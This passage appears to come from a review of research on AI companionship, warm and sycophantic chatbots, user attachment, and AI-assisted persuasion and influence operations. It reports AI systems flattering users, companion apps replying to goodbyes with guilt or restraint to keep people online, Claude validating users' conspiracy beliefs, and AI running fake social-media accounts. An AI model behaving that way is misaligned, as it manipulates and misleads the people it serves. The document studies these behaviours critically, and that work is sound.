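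The multiplier λ sets the strength of the steering. The model behaves as usual at 0, is warmest at +1 and is coldest at −1. The other two versions used +0.5 and −0.5. In a test where simulated users asked for a different style, such as that of a close friend, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered versions of Llama shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

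The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Llama's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from the AI agreeing with users rather than from its warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss their health, careers and relationships, and the other half government policy. They also randomised whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

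### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet long after gambling has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting, taken each week, was how sad people felt that their conversations were over.

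In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by about 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful at the start or later.

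Wanting did not fade in the same way. The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal matters | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
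| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |

Sadness at the end of the week grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the AI, and this feeling also declined faster with the warm versions. After a single conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later.

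These are all ratings, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month of conversations, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. But people also often said goodbye to the coldest version, and goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, so some participants may just have been polite.

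Kirk and colleagues plotted a dose-response curve for each outcome, with λ as the dose. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers suggest that an AI's strong displays of emotion and claims to have lived a life put people off, much as an almost human robot can.

They also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same kind of warmth. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, and scores had been rising since 2023. Developers were therefore moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment. The comparison is approximate because an AI grader scored single replies to test prompts. People may also respond differently to more capable models than they did to Llama.

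The averages combine different reactions. About 45 per cent of participants came to like and want the AI more, and 18 per cent came to like and want it less. Another 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. If the warm AI also discusses emotional matters and the cold one discusses politics, the estimate is one more for every 11. The groups include people with any rise or fall, however small, so showing this pattern falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

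The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the AI's warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. Giving the AI access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. An AI may therefore become someone's regular adviser without being especially warm or remembering much of their earlier conversations, if that person gets into the habit of bringing it their problems.

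### Mood, loneliness and health

People felt about 2.5 points out of 100 better after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage also shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups scored the same on average on a combined measure of well-being, anxiety and depression (interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). They differed by 0.04 on loneliness and social connection (interval −0.02 to 0.10). Large average benefits or harms are therefore unlikely at this level of use.

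People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also found no significant effect of chatbot design on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 981 people a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

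The people who chose to use the chatbot most had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. A survey of companion users would find the same correlation, and without a trial like this one, people could easily mistake it for an effect of the technology.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers picked subjects on which uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.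 Because they had a neutral group, they could separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of disapproval, which Cheng and colleagues could not do in their experiments on conflicts.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family. The neutral group was clearly more inclined to ask friends and family. In the sycophantic group, that gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (about 6 points out of 100), so by the end participants were nearly as inclined to ask the AI. The difference between the groups appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

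People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is about 3 points on a 100-point scale. They did not spend measurably less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard people judged their friends by. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

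The statistics fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody randomised how understood people felt. The researchers registered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the result also needs repeating. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they tested another explanation, that a sycophantic AI turns users against whoever they are in conflict with. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to the neutral one did.

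Some effects of single conversations did not build up over the three weeks. Rathje and colleagues found that a validating chatbot made people surer of their political views and more inclined to rate themselves above average. In the longer trial, people in the sycophantic group were no more certain of their views, and no more likely to rate themselves above average, than those in the neutral group. Their conversations were about personal topics instead of political ones, which may explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate the effect of many flattering conversations by multiplying the effect of one.

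Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt slightly more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, while those in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood. The trials used different models and conversation topics, and it is unclear from these trials which difference matters.

In a final experiment, 500 people chatted briefly with each of the three versions, unlabelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

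Training a model on choices like these would make it more sycophantic. But each chat lasted only three turns, and in Kirk's trial, people found a warm AI more engaging at first than they did later. And nearly half the participants preferred a version that did not flatter them.

### Do people act on what an AI advises?

Many people say they act on an AI's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

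Neither figure measures persuasion. Someone who asks how to sleep better may already have planned to go to bed earlier. If the AI suggests that, they count as having followed its advice, even though the advice changed nothing. Subtracting the control group's figure doesn't remove this problem, because its members received different advice about different things. A better trial would give people with the same problem either the AI's advice or none, and record what each group did. People may also say they followed advice when they barely tried it.

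People do seem to follow an AI's advice on more than trivial matters. Participants reported following more than 60 per cent of the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Most of the problems were fairly ordinary, though, and the researchers' software blocked potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without that software, about 1 per cent of participants would have received at least one such reply.

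Giving the AI personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. This effect is small, but it came from a single conversation, and Luettgau and colleagues think it could be larger for an AI that remembers hundreds of them. People who received more flattery were also more likely to follow the advice, but this analysis was exploratory, and the participants had helped to shape the conversations. Advice on personal problems brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

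### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

None of these results shows whether attachment makes an AI more persuasive. A user can miss an AI and ask its advice every day, and still reject its recommendation of a political party. To test this, researchers would have to give people a warm or a cold AI for several weeks, have both versions argue for the same new position, and compare how much each group's views changed. No published trial appears to have reported such a test.

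Kirk and colleagues have collected data on whether an AI influenced participants in a trial lasting weeks. Each week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked with it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In conversations about policy, the AI argued for a position, and participants rated their support before and after. The researchers preregistered an analysis of the AI's influence but have left the results for a separate paper.

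Even that analysis might miss a real effect, because the warm AI raised attachment by only about 6 points. Suppose an argument would move a fully attached user, at 100 on the scale, 10 points further than a user at 0. A 6-point difference in attachment would then add only 0.6 points of persuasion, which is hard to detect in one trial. A small group of very attached users could still be much easier to persuade than everyone else.

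The nearest published test is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group the AI had access to earlier conversations, in another it had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and in the third it had no prior information about the user. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day and became more willing to take its advice.

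At the end of the trial, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. Participants believed that bad suggestions could cost them part of a bonus. Those with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others. Those whose AI had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ideas, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests.

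This is mildly reassuring about personalisation but provides little evidence about attachment. The three groups felt equally close to the AI, so comparing them can't show the effect of closeness. Akbulut and colleagues also ran the task only once, after the fifth conversation, so they could not check whether people had become less critical over the week. Rejecting an impossible use for a household object takes only common sense, whereas a political or medical claim may be hard to check.

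Other evidence is correlational. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots asked people to donate to charity, and those who felt closer to the chatbot gave more, by about €1 for each additional point of closeness. Closeness may have made people more generous, but an appeal that persuaded someone to give may also have made them feel closer to the chatbot.

People also differ in how readily they bond with an AI. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions to chat once a week with a generic chatbot. By the third week, their view of it had begun to resemble their view of their own companion. If people who bond this readily also turned out to be easier to persuade, a survey of companion users could not show whether the cause was the bond or their own disposition.

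Researchers sometimes build rapport into a persuasion experiment. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), they told an AI adviser to argue for a set answer, whether or not it was correct, and to win the participant's trust. But the conversations had a five-minute limit, which is too short for the kind of attachment that Kirk and colleagues observed.

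Attachment to an AI companion could plausibly make a user easier or harder to persuade. Users may trust a companion more than a stranger, but many people value a sycophantic AI because it takes their side. If it starts to argue with them, it loses some of its appeal, and they may object more strongly than they would to a stranger. An attached user might therefore be easy to push further towards views they already favour, but no easier than anyone else to talk out of them.

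So far, the trials better support a different route, in which attachment leads to more conversations without making each one more persuasive. A month of talking with a warm AI made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, and three weeks with a sycophantic one made them more inclined to ask it for advice. Even this evidence is mainly about stated intentions, because the researchers paid participants to keep coming back and did not measure how many would have returned without pay.

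## Records of companion use: surveys, chat logs and court cases

In the trials of attachment, researchers paid people to talk to an AI they had not chosen. Surveys, chat logs and lawsuits record how people use AI in ordinary life, but they have no control group, so they are weaker evidence of how AI affects people.

### How many people use AI for company

Before their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 British adults taking part about their earlier use of AI. In the past year, 33 per cent had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8 per cent who did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Only 5 per cent had used AI designed for companionship, while 68 per cent had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. The 68 per cent is presumably a share of the people who had sought company or support, since only 33 per cent of the whole sample had done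 so.

Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have used AI in this way. The odds of doing so fell by about 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 25-year-old had roughly 1.8 times the odds of a 55-year-old. The sample matched the British census, but people who volunteer to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may like AI more than most, so the true figures could be lower.

Kirk and colleagues cite reports that up to 70 per cent of American teenagers use AI companions. This figure can't be compared directly with the British ones. A survey that counts everyone who has ever tried a chatbot character will produce a much higher figure than one that counts only people who use one for daily support.

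Chat logs produce much smaller numbers. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, analysed 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations from its free and Pro plans. Personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological purpose, from coaching to romantic roleplay, made up 2.9 per cent of conversations, and companionship and roleplay about 0.5 per cent, according to Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship*.

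The survey and the logs can both be right, because the survey counts people and the logs count conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 33 of them use nine each for emotional support. A survey would find that 33 per cent of people use AI for support, while the logs would show it in about 3 per cent of conversations. Claude's users also do a lot of programming, which further lowers the share of conversations about emotional support.

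Some people end up with an AI companion without looking for one. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

### A small group of heavy users

Emotional use is very unevenly spread. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice, comparing a random sample of them with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages.

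Even among about 6,000 mostly English-speaking power users, the majority showed most of these signs rarely or never. But the signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. We may therefore learn little from average trial effects about the people who rely on AI most.

The researchers also followed power users over time. Emotional signs mostly held steady or declined, but increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in these people's lives caused the increase.

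### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the apps do when someone tries to leave. It first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

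They then tested six popular apps with GPT-4o playing the user, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real". GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a standard goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. They found none on the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish.

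The average includes both mild and serious replies. About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. Another third claimed that leaving would hurt the companion, or described physically stopping the user. These more serious replies followed about one in eight goodbyes on the five apps.

The audit also does not show that the companies designed the replies to keep people online. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may refuse to let someone leave because its creator wrote it that way. But a companion app can let users leave, as Flourish does.

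De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye, received a randomly chosen reply, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
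|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

According to the abstract, the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was very low because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective reply, which promised "one more thing", kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. Some of the extra messages were just people asking what the thing was.

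Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people objected and then left. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and three-quarters said again that they were leaving. About a third of those whose companion had "grabbed" them reacted with discomfort or hostility. Many others were polite despite the pressure.

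Guilt did not explain any of the extra engagement, but the participants had chatted with the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find its pleas harder to dismiss. A further experiment found no difference in how well the hint worked after 5-minute and 15-minute chats, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond.

In the table, the hint kept people on the app longest and had no detectable effect on their wish to quit, whereas guilt and restraint made them want to quit. A company that learned from its own data could therefore settle on the hint, the subtler tactic, without deciding to manipulate anyone.

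### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers, provided 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, one Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

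About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user, often over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. The category also included conversations in which Claude made up information, so not every severe case involved a delusion.

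"Potential" means that a conversation could mislead someone, not that it did, so the researchers searched separately for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and then wrote "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may act after the conversation ends and never tell Claude.

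The ratings are imprecise. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" counts as a match by that measure. The reported rate of severe cases could therefore be far from the true rate.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by validating what they already suspected, and seldom by inventing something new. Users then built on its answers and returned for more validation. Under the earlier distinction, this is mainly entrenchment, although a vague suspicion can grow into a detailed conspiracy theory in the process. Even when a conversation contains signs of actual distortion, a single transcript can't show how firmly the person held the belief beforehand.

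Risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8 per cent of these had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development. A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that about 6 per cent of a million conversations sought advice on what to do next. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

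The 9 per cent is far below the rate at which Cheng and colleagues found chatbots endorsing their users' actions. But Cheng's team counted any endorsement, whereas Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept its praise in proportion. The two studies also covered different models, so the gap does not measure how much sycophancy has declined.

Sharma and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether attachment makes people easier to influence, a question the trials left open. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users seemed strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This fits the idea that attachment increases influence, but a crisis could make someone both cling to an AI and believe unlikely things. A classifier is also more likely to detect both attachment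 and distortion in a long conversation, simply because there is more text.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted or judged against their own values. A developer that relied on these ratings would learn about mistakes that users noticed, but would also reward some that went unnoticed.

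### Delusions and other crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

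OpenAI's 0.07 per cent and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of people who show possible symptoms in a week, however well ChatGPT responds to them, while Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude itself might severely mislead someone.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that three in every 10,000 users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier finds all three but wrongly flags four others. The estimate would be 0.07 per cent instead of 0.03, and most of the people flagged would not have these symptoms. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives and that its estimates may change materially. A classifier can also miss people, which would make the estimate too low.

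Many of the people in OpenAI's figures would have been ill without ChatGPT. To estimate how many became ill because of it, researchers would need to know how common the same symptoms are among similar people who don't use it. The phrase "chatbot psychosis", as in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, suggests that chatbots cause the illness, but OpenAI's figures cannot establish that.

The evidence that chatbots sometimes respond badly to people with delusions is much stronger. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's own standard 27 per cent of the time, and an October update met it 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower. The company does not report whether ChatGPT's users fared any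 better after the update.

Anthropic and OpenAI measured their own products with their own definitions, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. The companies have an interest in reporting low rates, although some of these findings, such as the thumbs-up ratings, are unflattering. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions, so another company could apply the same test to its own chatbot.

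### What a lawsuit can establish

Kirk and colleagues note that concerns about AI companies putting engagement before safety have led to lawsuits after the deaths of young users. De Freitas and colleagues cite disputes involving Character.ai and Chai. In the Character.ai dispute, a mother believes a chatbot was responsible for her son's suicide.

Her belief is an allegation about cause, and a chat transcript can prove only part of it. A complete transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, including whether it encouraged the person or directed them to help, and how long the conversation lasted, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. A court could find that a company failed in its duties without deciding whether a safer chatbot would have saved a life, and a settlement may leave both questions undecided.

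In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI concedes that its systems have not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations and lists safeguards in long conversations among the things it needs to improve. This admission makes it more plausible that a chatbot failed someone over weeks of heavy use, but does not establish what happened in any particular case.

The number of lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs either. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT, some will die even if ChatGPT never makes anyone worse, and their families may sue. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline, because they have no reason to sue.

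## AI in real campaigns: recorded operations, reach and cost

AI companies' records also cover people who use chatbots to influence others. The records show fairly well what these people produced, less well who saw it, and hardly ever whether anyone changed their mind.

### Operations that AI companies caught

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert propaganda and publishes reports on some of them. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scam and hacking networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spread, but not whether anyone believed it. In Category 1, the material stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. In Category 4 it reached mainstream media, and in Category 5 prominent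 people such as politicians amplified it.

The table shows operations that OpenAI reported in 2026. Three come from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the Chinese campaigns from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the fake institute from *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The last two rows rely on two news articles about a further October report, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* and Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*.

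| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Recorded reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Fake institute run from Russia | Posts promoting its website | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian Rybar network | Batches of comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post | High 3 |
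| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Single-digit reactions on Facebook; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", Russian propaganda in Africa | Long articles | At most about 3,000 followers per page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
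| "Dark Clark", a Russian front organisation in Latin America | Internal reports | Public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 |

The operations that spread furthest relied on methods much older than AI. Dark Clark hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, to interview experts and write reports. Bogus Bylines offered articles to real editors under seven invented journalists' names. AI made the writing and translation easier, but the operations reached their audience through the outlets.

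In one case from the Fish Food operation, a single prompt produced seven posts, and six different accounts on X published one each. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. They may not explain the whole difference in views, since the larger account also got more views per follower, but an operator with no audience would have gained little from better wording.

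In 2025, Anthropic described a more automated operation, in which a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

These records could understate or overstate what operations achieve. The companies only report operations that they detect on their own products, so the most skilful may be missing. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found that the campaign's videos had single-digit views. Operators have reasons to exaggerate. According to CNA, those behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents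 in Latin America that they could take credit for. The Category 5 rating is also hard to interpret, because some of the official comments that Fakti mentions were denials.

An operation can also do harm without persuading the public. The same Chinese user described filing thousands of false complaints against a dissident to get his account restricted. In a scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, advertisements led Indonesian men to a flirtatious AI "receptionist", then to human "mentors" who used ChatGPT to pressure them into ever larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. A scam can make money by persuading a tiny fraction of the people it reaches, whereas an election campaign usually has to persuade many more.

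### A propaganda site that doubled its output

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the Russian-backed site DCWeekly before and after its operators started using AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output. In a survey experiment, articles from after the site adopted AI were about as persuasive as those from before.

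The study is good evidence that AI let a working propaganda outlet publish more without losing quality, but not that the outlet persuaded twice as many people. Doubling the number of articles doesn't increase reach if the same people visit the site and still read three each. More articles could still help by covering more subjects or appearing in more searches, but the survey experiment didn't measure that.

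By making writing cheaper, AI may change who can run an operation more than how well it works. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, says AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such operations.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to measuring persuasion in ordinary life, but without the consent of the people they studied. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI to write well over 1,000 replies and posted them from accounts that looked human. Some of the accounts were presented as belonging to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who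 opposed Black Lives Matter.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They and many users objected strongly, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. According to a draft of their results, the AI's replies earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Replies tailored to the person's posting history did about as well as untailored ones, as in most of the survey experiments on personalisation.

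The draft never went through peer review, and its comparison with humans is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to a human or an AI. Many human replies on the forum are quick remarks or jokes, while the AI wrote a full argument every time, so the gap partly reflects effort. A delta is also an easy public courtesy, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The false identities may also have helped, since an invented experience is hard to check and awkward to question.

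Even so, these people were not paid to read anything and did not know they were in a study. The AI accounts needed no followers, because they replied to people who were already waiting for an answer. But most people who post a political opinion online are not asking anyone to change it, so this audience was unusually receptive.

### The 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-made political advertisements rose sharply before the American midterm elections of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 such advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that by late November the estimate was at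 least $187 million, and that more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans. Both totals are probably too low, because the use of AI is hard to detect.

Many of the advertisements were openly absurd. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies inside a Trojan horse, plotting to take over Michigan. Another showed a Republican senator dancing with a Democratic congresswoman.

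The claim in NHPR's headline that the advertisements did not sway voters rests on the opinions of strategists and analysts. Many of the Republicans supported by the advertisements lost, but their losses are poor evidence that the advertisements failed, because the president's party usually does badly in midterms and might have done worse without them. No published experiment seems to have compared voters who saw these advertisements with voters who did not. The best guide to their effect is still the research on ordinary political advertisements, which have small effects in well-known contests. AI makes an advertisement cheaper to produce, but the campaign still has to pay to show it.

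Public concern about the advertisements may have been greater than their persuasive effect. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election.

### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated in May 2025 what a campaign would pay to persuade people with a chatbot. They divided the cost of one contact by the lasting effect of that contact:

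cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact / lasting effect per contact

In the first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for in-state tuition by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. The researchers combined this figure with advertising prices and the results of their own attempts to find people willing to chat.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
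|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 per chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot on a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot appears cheaper only because the researchers assumed that it would keep all of its survey effect in real life, while an advertisement would keep 1 per cent, the lowest answer in their survey of experts. With the experts' median answer of 14 per cent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It would cost less than even the cheapest chatbot if it kept more than about 2 per cent of its effect.

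Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because someone typing replies to a chatbot is paying attention and someone shown an advertisement may not be. But Chen and colleagues also found that people who reached the chatbot through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did, and acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect. The term "persuaded voter" is also generous, since the 5 points are for a policy on tuition fees, not for a candidate.

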